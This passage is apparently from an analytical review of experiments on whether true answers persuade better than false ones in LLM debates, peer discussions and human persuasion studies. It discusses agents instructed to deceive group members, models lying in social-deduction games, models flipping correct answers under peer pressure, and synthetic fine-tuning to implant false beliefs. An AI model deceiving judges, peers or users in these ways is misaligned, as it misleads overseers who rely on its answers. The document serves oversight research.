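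Some of the truth advantage came from models conceding. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models assigned to defend day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Overall, models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only 1 of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. With the 12 concessions among the 677 conversations left out, the overall truth advantage weakened and narrowly missed significance (p = .053), though the link with confidence became stronger.

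### People who argued against their own answers

In the last experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another person. Both GPT-5 and the human persuaders argued for an assigned side. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a truth advantage of 15 points. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, an advantage of 32 points. The difference between these advantages wasn't statistically significant (p = .27), so it is only weak evidence that truth helps models less than it helps people.

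GPT-5 beat the human persuaders by 13 points when arguing for the truth and by 30 points when arguing for a falsehood. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar pattern with human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both steered participants to wrong answers more effectively than people did, but only one of the two was better at steering them to correct answers. Models may gain less than people do from arguing for the truth because they are better at defending false answers.

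The human persuaders also make it possible to separate truth from belief. They had all answered the questions themselves before receiving a side to defend, and about half of the time they had to argue against their own answer. Rearranging Jones and colleagues' success rates by whether the persuader had been right gives the following:

| Persuader's own first answer | Argued for the true answer | Argued for the false answer | Truth advantage |
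|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| Wrong | 74% | 43% | 31 points |

If belief had made people more persuasive, the advantage should have been smaller in the second row, where belief worked against the truth. In the notation above, the first row is $\tau + \beta$ and the second is $\tau - \beta$. Both are about 30 points, so $\tau$ is about 30 points and $\beta$ is about zero.

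Jones and colleagues instead emphasise that people did worst when they argued for a false answer that they had also thought was false, which may mean that they found it hard to lie. This could explain the 26%, but not why people did best when they argued for a true answer that they had first thought was false. Persuaders who had been wrong did better by 17 or 18 points, whether they argued for the true answer or the false one. Perhaps they tended to be wrong on confusing questions, where it was also easier to change someone's mind.

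These estimates come from only 123 conversations, so each truth advantage has a standard error of about 12 points. A persuader who first got the question wrong may have realised the mistake while preparing to argue for the truth. The persuader always disagreed with the participant, so those who argued for the truth always faced someone who was wrong. Some of the 30 points may therefore reflect what participants knew rather than the quality of the arguments.

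### What a clean test would need

A clean test with models would need persuaders that hold some false beliefs and argue equally well for both sides, and targets with no opinion on the answer. Researchers have met each of these conditions at least partly, but in separate experiments.

The simplest way to find false beliefs is to use questions that the model gets wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes defended a wrong answer that was also its own. Judges believed a lone consultant defending its own answer about as often when that answer was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that being right did little to make the model more persuasive when it already believed its answer. However, models make more mistakes on hard questions, where judges are also more likely to go wrong.

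Implanting a false belief would avoid this difference between questions. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how deeply models believe such claims, including false advice on baking cakes, and found that invented chats can work as well as documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the method sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, so researchers can't assume it has worked.

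*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a model once to treat any statement inside a special tag as something it already knows. In some tests this works nearly as well as training on each claim separately, but in others it falls short. If the method became reliable, researchers could have the same model argue the same side of the same question twice, changing only what it believed.

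Equal skill at arguing both sides is harder to achieve. Researchers have trained debaters to win from whichever side they are given, which should make them less reluctant to defend false answers but doesn't guarantee equal skill. Training until both sides win equally often would be circular, because it would remove the truth advantage along with any difference in skill. It would be better to match skill on invented questions whose answers are decided by coin toss, and then measure the truth advantage on real questions. On the invented questions, the model could practise arguing against implanted beliefs without the facts favouring either side.

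Targets without an opinion are the easiest to find. Michael and colleagues' judges mostly started near 50% because they hadn't read the stories, and Carro and colleagues' later experiments balanced people who began with true and false beliefs. But a target who knows nothing about a subject may be unable to notice a false argument, so finding no advantage for truth with such targets wouldn't show that truth never helps. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, truth gave the model no advantage in the last conversation, which was about the question each person felt least sure of.

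The target should therefore have no view on the answer but some way to check the arguments. Hidden-text debates with verified quotations meet both conditions, but they make it harder to give the persuader a false belief. The persuader's belief and evidence come from the same text, so a researcher who changed the text to mislead the persuader would also change what it could quote.

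## Peer discussions with no judge

In a peer discussion, nobody assigns sides, so a member that spreads a false answer does so by mistake. Every member argues for its own answer, so members arguing for the true answer are no longer more likely to believe their own side, as they were in most experiments with assigned speakers. Discussions usually last two to five rounds, and the group's final answer is the one most members give at the end. If true answers spread more easily than false ones, the average member should become more accurate from round to round.

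Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found little sign of this. They also built a mathematical model in which discussion does not change the average member's accuracy.

### Beliefs as running counts

In their model, an agent's belief consists of a count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one believes the correct answer with a probability of 60%. Each round has four steps:

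1. Every agent picks an answer at random in proportion to its counts, much as a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
2. Every agent reads its neighbours' answers, along with its own.
3. For each answer it reads, it adds 1 to the count for that answer.
4. The new counts determine what it is likely to say in the next round.

Suppose three agents all read one another and all start with counts of 3 and 2. They then have the same counts after the first round too, which depend on how many of them happened to answer correctly:

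| Correct answers | Probability | New counts | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75% |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives $0.024 + 0.144 + 0.270 + 0.162 = 0.600$, so the expected belief is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays the same.

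The general proof is short. Let $p$ be an agent's belief in the correct answer, $S$ the sum of its counts, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If its neighbours' average belief is also $p$, it can expect $np$ of those answers to be correct, and its expected new belief is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

Voting helps in this model. Before any discussion, each of the three agents is right 60% of the time, and a majority of them is right 64.8% of the time. After one round of discussion, the majority is right 64.2% of the time. The agents are as accurate as before on average, but they are more likely to be wrong together because they have all read the same answers.

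The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of its neighbours, counting itself. This is true if all agents start alike and read everyone. Choi and colleagues show how the condition can fail with three agents in a line, where the middle one reads both of the others and each outer one reads only the middle one. All three start with counts of 1 and 1, and only the first answers correctly. After one round, their beliefs in the correct answer are 50%, 40% and 25%. Continuing the calculation for another round gives expected beliefs of 48.3%, 39.4% and 27.5%. The outer agents have moved towards the middle one, and the middle one has moved slightly towards the average of all three. If only the first agent had answered wrongly, the beliefs would have moved by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so an uneven network doesn't favour the truth either.

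The theorem depends heavily on step 3, where every answer adds 1, whether it is correct or wrong and however good the reasons for it are. The theorem therefore assumes that truth has no persuasive advantage. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds for real language models.

### How flat the curves are

Choi and colleagues ran discussions among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single copy scored 72.1% on average and a majority vote without discussion scored 76.9%. A vote after two rounds of discussion scored 73.8%, and after five rounds 70.5%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 62.0% for one copy, 72.4% for a vote without discussion, and 69.3% and 67.6% after two and five rounds. Voting produced nearly all of the benefit of using several agents, and discussion reduced that benefit.

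The theorem is about the average member, though, not the vote. Choi and colleagues call members' average accuracy "essentially flat" over five rounds, and that fits some tasks. Qwen's average stayed at 80.2% on medical questions and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions. But it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, a large drop even for a test of only 126 questions.

The curves also seem to leave out the first exchange, because the paper numbers the independent answers as round 0 and the curves start at round 1. A single copy of Qwen scored 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but members averaged 77.4% in round 1. On simple arithmetic, the single copy scored 81.4% and members averaged 54.0%. Scores on multiple-choice questions hardly differed. Persuasion may not have caused the lower scores, since answers were limited to 512 tokens and a model commenting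 on four other solutions could run out of space before stating a number.

Answer formatting can greatly affect these results. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from the GSM8K transcripts with an older method, discussion appeared to beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the earlier evidence for discussion may therefore have come from software that failed to extract correct answers.

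They also tried to make the discussion favor correct answers. In one version, an agent with a correct answer could no longer change it, which raised accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%. This requires the answer key, so it only shows how much there is to gain from preventing switches away from correct answers. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the key. Agents either kept an answer that matched the majority or switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. Accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to about 75%, still below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

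### Giving correct answers more weight

Expected belief in the correct answer would rise if correct answers counted for more than wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose weighting each agent's answer by its stated confidence. They prove that expected belief in the correct answer then rises, provided that more confident answers are more often correct.

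In the three-agent example, suppose correct answers are the more confident ones, so a correct answer adds 1.5 to the counts and a wrong one adds 0.5. The expected belief after one round is then 67.8% instead of 60%. If wrong answers are the more confident ones and the weights are reversed, the expected belief falls to 51.9%. Confidence therefore helps only if agents are more confident when they are right, and language models often sound sure when they are wrong.

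Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They rewarded correct answers and scored the stated confidence with a logarithmic rule. Under this rule, before scaling, an agent that is 90% sure loses 0.1 points if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong, while one that is 50% sure loses 0.7 either way. The training also taught agents to use other agents' stated confidence.

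With five agents and five rounds, these discussions beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons across six benchmarks and two models. The margin was sometimes only 0.2 points, and some of it may come from the additional training rather than from confidence. A better comparison is with models that Zhu and colleagues trained to give correct final answers without rewarding accurate confidence. When both kinds of discussion started from a varied set of answers, the models with confidence training scored about 1.4 points higher on average, a small effect in the direction the theorem predicts.

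Another way to create a drift is to have agents check the solutions they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a step to the counting model in which each agent forms its own opinion of the discussion, which they call private critique. Suppose that this critique adds a total of $m$ to an agent's counts, with a share $q$ going to the correct answer, and that each answer it reads adds $w$. The expected change in belief is then

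$$\frac{m(q - p)}{S + m + wn}.$$

If the critique favors the correct answer only as much as the agent already did, $q = p$ and the agent's expected belief does not change. In the three-agent example, a critique with a weight of 2 that puts 80% of that weight on the correct answer raises the expected belief from 60% to 64%. If it puts only 50% there, the expected belief falls to 58%.

The benefit shrinks with every round because the counts keep growing. If the critique always stays 20 points ahead of the agent's belief, the gains in the first three rounds are 4, 2.7 and 2 points, and the total grows only logarithmically. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes voting less useful. In Liu and colleagues' bound on voting errors, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

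To improve private critique, they trained models on mathematics problems in two stages. The model first wrote several solutions to a problem. It then received two of these solutions in random order, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and chose a final answer. Training rewarded correct answers at both stages.

They tested groups of five on four collections of competition problems. With ordinary training, which covered only the first stage, one round of discussion lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 54.2% to 53.6%. With training on both stages, discussion raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training on both stages increased the gain from discussion from 0.1 points to 3.5. Two of the collections have only 30 problems each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. On three of the four collections, accuracy rose in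 the early rounds and later declined, as the theory suggests.

The models with ordinary training could solve many of these problems, but they gained almost nothing from reading other solutions. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't make a model good at choosing between two worked answers. Training improved that skill, but it relied on rewards from an answer key, and supervisors won't have one for the questions that matter most.

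### When harmful flips outnumber beneficial ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found more losses than gains, whereas the counting model predicts that the two balance. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three, some with copies of one model and some mixed. The groups discussed 100 questions from each of three benchmarks for two rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times.

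Accuracy was lower after the discussion than in a vote beforehand in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark. The largest drop was 12 points, from 40.0% to 28.0%, when one Llama and two Mistrals discussed general-knowledge questions. The largest gain was 5.6 points, when one copy of each model discussed the same benchmark. Even a group with a majority of strong models, two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral, did slightly worse on all three benchmarks after discussion.

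All ten groups got worse on common-sense questions, but six improved slightly on school mathematics, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. True answers may have had some advantage in mathematics because a calculation is easier to check than a claim about which of two similar words fits better.

Wynn and colleagues report more harmful flips than beneficial ones. They appear to measure both as shares of all answers, rather than as shares of the answers that started out right or wrong. As in the earlier example with 100 agents, a larger number of harmful flips doesn't by itself show that false arguments persuade better than true ones.

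For some groups, we can infer more about the rates from the starting accuracy. Mistral answered 34% of the general-knowledge questions correctly on its own, and three copies of it went from 33.6% to 24.4% after discussion. Because they started with roughly two wrong answers for every correct one, harmful flips could outnumber beneficial ones only if members abandoned correct answers at more than about twice the rate at which they corrected wrong ones.

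Even this could happen without persuasive falsehoods. On a question with four options, a member that switches answers at random always ends up wrong if it started out correct, but has only a one in three chance of becoming correct if it started out wrong. Random switching alone would make the rate of harmful switches three times the rate of beneficial ones. Any comparison of switches on multiple-choice questions has this bias against the truth, unless the researchers count only switches to an answer that somebody proposed.

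Correct members were most likely to give up their answer when nobody else agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. Harmful flips didn't decrease, and in many cases they increased.

### The same comparison with rates

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read six short messages from invented peers, and answer again. Each message stated an answer, such as "I go with (B)", without giving reasons. The six peers all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the correct answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one.

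The table shows how often models changed their answers when none of the peers had a title such as "team leader".

| Model | Correct to wrong, split peers | Correct to wrong, all peers wrong | Wrong to correct, split peers | Wrong to correct, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
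| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Unanimously wrong peers raised the harmful rate by 47 points, while unanimously correct peers raised the beneficial rate by only 19. Qu and colleagues also express these effects as odds ratios of 28.5 and 5.2. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the first figure means that the odds of abandoning a correct answer were 28.5 times as high with unanimously wrong peers as with split ones. (The percentages in the bottom row give ratios of only about 9 and 2. The published ones come from a regression, and are probably larger because it allows for differences between models and between questions.)

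The contrast between 28.5 and 5.2 exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead a model than to correct it, because the split peers used as the baseline already favor the correct answer. It has three of the six votes, and no wrong answer has more than one. Switching to unanimously correct peers adds three votes for the correct answer, while switching to unanimously wrong peers removes all three and gives one wrong answer six. For example, Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time in both directions, but its harmful rate rose by 91 points and its beneficial rate by only 43, because split peers had already corrected more than half of its errors.

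Comparing the unanimous conditions with each other gives a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. Part of that gap could still reflect question difficulty, since the questions a model first gets wrong are usually harder. The fairest comparison in the paper uses only models that started out wrong. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of these models switched to it. When six peers agreed on the correct answer, between 51.5% and 54.0% switched, depending on whether one of the peers had a title. These models therefore adopted an unsupported wrong answer about as readily as an unsupported correct one, or slightly more readily.

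Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to what their peers believe. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed about 44%. When all six committed to an answer but were split, the four models changed 34.9%. Without a control in which peers are unsure, a study could easily count a small model's instability as persuasion.

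### What reasons add to a bare answer

In Qu and colleagues' experiment, peers swayed models without giving any arguments. Some of that influence might come from the mere presence of other speakers. However, in a separate 2026 experiment, a wrong answer also swayed models strongly when it was repeated with no speaker attached. Repetition can therefore sway models even when it doesn't suggest that several speakers agree.

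In another of Qu and colleagues' tests, the number of peers endorsing an answer also mattered more than whether it was correct. Of six peers, between one and five had titles and endorsed one answer, while the rest endorsed another. Going from one titled peer to five raised the rate at which models switched to their answer by about 30 percentage points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. Each added title also added a vote, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from authority.

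Giving an argument does have an effect beyond stating the answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), wrong reasoning about the specific question made models adopt a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points more often than the bare answer did. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that a user's rebuttal was more persuasive when it contained detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong.

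These results contradict the assumption that models only count answers, but they don't necessarily contradict the theorem. If an answer with reasons adds 3 to the counts instead of 1, whether right or wrong, the expected belief is $(Sp + 3np)/(S + 3n)$, which is still $p$. Reasons make beliefs move further in each round, but they favour the truth only if good reasons carry more weight than bad ones. Measuring that requires giving models true and false answers, with and without reasons, and checking whether reasons add more weight to the true ones. We can't infer this from the 22.6 points alone, because they concern only wrong answers.

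Reasoning that a model writes itself affects it differently from reasoning that it reads. When Qu and colleagues told models to think step by step, unanimously wrong peers misled them 36.5% of the time instead of 63.9%. But the models also stuck with a wrong first answer more often when their peers were unanimously correct. Their earlier reasoning remained in the conversation, and the researchers suspect that the models kept following it whether or not it was sound.

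Asking models to reconsider after reading the peers' answers had a similar effect. The harmful rate when peers were unanimously wrong fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and the beneficial rate when they were unanimously correct fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Many models went back to their first answer. Liu and colleagues' training is more encouraging because it rewarded models for picking the sound solution out of two, instead of just making them harder to persuade.

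### Why peers count and judges weigh

A model that knows nothing about its peers except their answers should usually take a clear majority seriously, for the same reason that a group of good judges is more likely to be right than a single one.

From the second round on, the answers are no longer independent. In the three-agent example, every second answer already reflects the same three first answers, but each agent treats it as new evidence. A chance majority in the first round can therefore grow into a firm consensus. Voting before the discussion avoids this because it counts each independent answer once.

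In a two-sided debate, each answer has one advocate, so the judge has no majority to follow and must consider the arguments or fall back on what it already knew. Each debater also has a reason to point out the other's errors. In a typical peer discussion, each model receives the others' reasoning as "additional advice", with instructions to give an updated answer, but none is assigned to find out why the answers differ.

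A model's role in the conversation affects whether it accepts an argument, even when the arguments are the same. Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user presented it as a reply to their answer than when they evaluated both positions side by side. A peer is closer to the first situation because it has already given an answer and is then told that others disagree. Judges can end up in the same position if they deliberate with one another. This happened in Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, where correct minorities gave in to the majority.

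A judge asked to weigh arguments may not do so. Some of Elasky and colleagues' judges mostly repeated the critic's opinion. But the difference between judges' and peers' roles suggests changing peer discussions to show each distinct answer about once, so that the models have fewer repeated answers to count.

Zhu and colleagues did something similar, but their aim was to start discussions with a wider range of answers. They sampled ten answers and kept the five that included as many different ones as possible. If seven of the ten are correct and the other three are all different, this rule keeps all three wrong answers and at most two correct ones. The share of correct answers then drops from 70% to 40% or less, which should make the discussion's results worse if models only count how many peers gave each answer.

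Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons with ordinary discussion, without any training. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, it went from 84.7% to 92.0%, slightly above the 90.8% from voting. The models must have done more than count answers on at least some questions. However, the larger sample also raised the share of questions where at least one of the five starting answers was correct, from 79% to 91% for Qwen. Removing only the duplicates from a fixed set of answers would show how much of the improvement comes from making the majority harder to see.

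## Groups with one agent told to deceive

In an ordinary peer discussion, false answers spread only by mistake. Several research teams have replaced one member with an agent instructed to persuade the others of a false answer. Accuracy usually falls, sometimes by half. Most of these experiments don't show that deceptive arguments beat truthful ones, because only the deceptive agent was trying to persuade anyone.

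### One deceiver among three

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran an early experiment of this kind with groups of three copies of the same model. They gave one copy a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and told it to convince the other two. All three first answered independently, then read one another's answers and replied in two more rounds. The majority answer at the end counted as the group's. They drew 100 questions from each of four tests, which covered academic subjects, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

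One question was why programs in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which data spills into neighbouring memory. The correct answer was that the languages' predefined functions don't check the boundaries of a text. Both honest copies of GPT-3.5 chose it at first. The deceiver argued for "no storage check in the external memory". One honest agent switched after the first exchange because it found this answer "more encompassing", and the other switched a round later.

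Amayuelas and colleagues measured persuasiveness by comparing the first round with the last. If the deceiver is persuasive, the majority answer should become less accurate, and the other members should agree with the deceiver more often. The table shows both measures and the accuracy of the two honest members, averaged over the four tests.

| Model in all three roles | Honest members' accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Agreement with the deceiver |
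|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% → 73% | 67% → 67% | 30% → 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% → 31% | 47% → 23% | 24% → 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% → 26% | 37% → 18% | 20% → 59% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 49% → 35% | 41% → 27% | 23% → 47% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 53% → 40% | 44% → 33% | 27% → 45% |

GPT-4o seems to have resisted deception almost completely, but the GPT-4o agent told to deceive didn't always do so. It gave the correct answer 20% of the time in the first round and 9% of the time in the last. That drop probably explains much of the fall in agreement with it, since the other agents had agreed with it when it was right. Because GPT-4o was tested only against itself, we can't tell whether the deception failed because GPT-4o is hard to fool or because it is bad at lying.

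When Amayuelas and colleagues extended discussions of the questions about misconceptions to as many as nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to a wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger groups, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. Warning the honest agents that someone might be trying to mislead them helped most models.

### Damage without persuasion

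A deceiver lowers a group's accuracy even if it persuades no other agent, because it has a vote. Amayuelas and colleagues consider three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time. The agents' majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If one agent always answers wrongly, the other two must both be right, which happens in only $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of cases, a drop of 25.6 points. The figures in the table mostly avoid this problem, because the deceiver voted in both the first and last rounds.

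A deceiver can also do damage just by being stubborn. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, true and false answers carry equal weight. Take the same three agents as before, with counts of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, and replace one of them with an agent that always gives the wrong answer. An honest agent now reads its own answer, the other honest agent's and the deceiver's. Its expected belief in the correct answer falls from 60% to

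$$\frac{3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0}{8} = 52.5\%.$$

If the stubborn agent always gives the correct answer instead, the expected belief rises to

$$\frac{3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1}{8} = 65\%.$$

The falsehood moves belief by 7.5 points and the truth by only 5, although the model applies the same rule to both. The stubborn agent shifts the honest agents' belief by one eighth of the maximum possible change in its direction. Because the honest agents start with 60 points of correct belief, that maximum is 60 points toward the falsehood and 40 toward the truth.

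Amayuelas and colleagues designed their deceiver to stick to its answer. They reminded it of its assigned answer in every round and told it to argue for that answer and against the others. They gave the two honest agents only the usual instructions for a peer discussion, which invited them to reconsider their answers.

### A forceful lie against a plain truth

The same imbalance affects the shark debate and the others that Agarwal and Khanna ran, where a neutral explanation of the correct answer faced an emotional argument for a false one. Their basic measure is the override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. They consider a confident error worse than a hesitant one, so they also calculate a confidence-weighted override rate:

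$$\frac{\sum_i o_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the judge picks the false answer to question $i$ and 0 if it picks the true one. The judge's confidence, $c_i$, is its rating of its own certainty multiplied by the probability that the model assigns internally to the likelier of the two answers. For example, if the judge rates its certainty 4 out of 5, which counts as 0.8, and the model gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.92, then $c_i = 0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$.

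If the judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, the override rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.45 when it is wrong, the confidence-weighted rate is 18%. With the two confidence levels reversed, it is 46%. A weighted rate below the plain one means that the judge's confidence is lower, on average, when it is wrong than when it is right.

Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using one model family for all three roles, and varied the length limit from 30 to 300 words. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest with answers of around 90 to 120 words. The rate was also higher for most models on questions that TruthfulQA doesn't class as adversarial, although these should be less tricky. Judges usually reported lower confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest models, still reported fairly high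 confidence in its wrong answers.

They conclude that rhetorical style can sway a judge towards a false answer. That may well be true, but their experiment can't show it because the false side was always forceful and the true side always neutral. They would need to swap the styles. For example, a judge might pick the true answer 70% of the time in the original design and 90% of the time when the true side is the forceful one. The odds in favour of truth would be 2.3 to 1 and 9 to 1. If style multiplies the odds by the same factor whichever side uses it, the odds with equal styles are

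$$\sqrt{2.33 \times 9} \approx 4.6,$$

or an accuracy of 82%. Both style and truth would matter. But if accuracy dropped to 30% after the swap, the odds with equal styles would be 1 to 1. The judge would simply prefer calm answers, and truth would have no advantage. The original condition alone is compatible with either result.

### An equally motivated advocate of the truth

Amayuelas and colleagues' groups need a similar control, in which one member is given the correct answer and otherwise the same instructions as the deceiver. In the GPT-3.5 groups, the honest members' accuracy fell from 56% to 31%, a net loss of 44% of their correct answers. An equally effective advocate of the truth would correct 44% of the wrong answers, raising accuracy from 56% to about 75%. A larger rise would suggest that truth helps, and a smaller one would suggest that it doesn't.

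Researchers should also ask the group the question again without any messages from peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* includes this condition, which measures how often models change an answer merely because someone asks them to reconsider.

Experiments with human targets come closest to having both controls. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* had the same persuaders steer people towards correct answers on some quiz questions and wrong answers on others, while a control group took the quiz alone. Human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered accuracy from about 70% to 62.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both raised and lowered accuracy more than the human persuaders did. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5 was more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. Neither result suggests that a motivated liar generally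 beats an equally motivated advocate of the truth.

The best evidence on what happens when both sides try equally hard to persuade a model comes from judged debates such as Khan and colleagues', where both debaters had the same task and the true side usually won. There is less evidence for groups without a judge. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Kumarappan and Mujoo that one correct dissenter can sharply reduce how often models give in to a wrong answer. This suggests that a truthful voice can offset some of the pressure to accept that answer, but a dissenter need not be trying to persuade anyone.

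In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) also matched motives, by giving persuaders the same goal whether they were told to deceive or to persuade without false claims. The models, which were negotiating a meeting time, got what they wanted more reliably by deceiving. The experiment therefore compares two methods of pursuing the same goal, rather than a case for a true answer with a case for a false one.

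### Games in which somebody has to lie

Social-deduction games give a minority of players a secret role and a reason to lie about it. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) presents a text-based game built for language models, in which players are locked in a house and must find a key to escape. One of them is a killer. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish.

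Discussion helped the innocent players on the whole. When GPT-3.5 played every role, they banished the killer in 43% of games with discussion and 32% without it. With GPT-3 Curie, a weaker model, the figures were 55% and 33%. Players who hadn't seen the murder gained the most, because they could learn from those who had. Eyewitnesses already knew who the killer was, so discussion could only mislead them. Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time after it, while GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly.

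In one transcript, Sally says she saw Lena kill Bryce. Lena replies that she was in the bathroom and that Sally is trying to frame her. Tim, the other survivor, saw nothing but finds Sally convincing. He is right that Lena did it, but he can't check, and a guilty Sally could have made the same accusation against an innocent Lena. Tim knows that one of the two is the killer. If killers always lied as convincingly as witnesses told the truth, their statements would leave him with a 50% chance of identifying which one.

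Games in which one agent is told to deceive provide little evidence about whether truth wins arguments. In a debate about a story, both sides have read it and the honest side can quote the passage that matters. In *Hoodwinked*, the players dispute what one of them did out of sight, and no argument can establish it. The roles also make it hard to separate the effect of telling the truth from the effect of a player's motive. The same problem arises in the commercial game Among Us, where impostors hide among a crew. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the game's rules require crewmates to cooperate and impostors to deceive.

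Win rates also depend on how many players are on each side. In a pilot for *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini played every role in a version of Among Us. Two impostors won all five games when they faced four crewmates, four of five games when they faced five, and two of five when they faced six. Five games per setting is a very small sample, but the results show that designers can make deception look strong or weak by adding or removing a player.

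### Deceiving and detecting

Comparisons between models under the same rules are more informative. O'Gara tested four models of increasing ability, pairing each as the killer with each as the innocents. The table shows how often the innocents banished the killer over 50 or 100 games per pairing. Ada and Curie are two versions of GPT-3.

| Innocents | Killer: Ada | Killer: Curie | Killer: GPT-3.5 | Killer: GPT-4 |
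|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara emphasises that more advanced models did better as killers. They were less likely to be banished than weaker models in 18 of 24 comparisons against the same innocents. O'Gara attributes this to more persuasive lies, because the advanced models were about as likely as weaker ones to murder in front of a witness, and their advantage came mainly from the votes of players who hadn't seen the murder.

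But the same table shows that more advanced models also did better as innocents, in 20 of 24 comparisons against the same killer. Replacing the two GPT-3 models with the two newer ones lowered the average banishment rate by 27 points when they played the killer and raised it by 23 points when they played the innocents, so these results don't suggest that deception improved much faster than detection. The one worrying result is that GPT-4 innocents banished a GPT-4 killer only 26% of the time, while GPT-3.5 innocents banished a GPT-3.5 killer 43% of the time.

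Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, are more pessimistic, inferring that progress at the frontier improves deception more than detection. Eighteen models played 2,054 games, each with two impostors and five crewmates. The instructions explained the rules without suggesting how to deceive. Each model received separate Elo ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher impostor ratings than the others, but smaller and older models matched them closely as crewmates. In 400 separate games between two models, Llama-3.3-70B won more as an impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

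Team size could explain part of this difference. The researchers assigned models to players at random, so a strong model usually had weaker teammates. If a team's strength is the average of its members', a model that is 100 points better raises a team of two impostors by 50 points but a team of five crewmates by only 20. Even if models differed as much in catching lies as in lying, their crewmate ratings would then be much closer together than their impostor ratings. The ratings also measure more than these two skills, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks and impostors by running out the clock.

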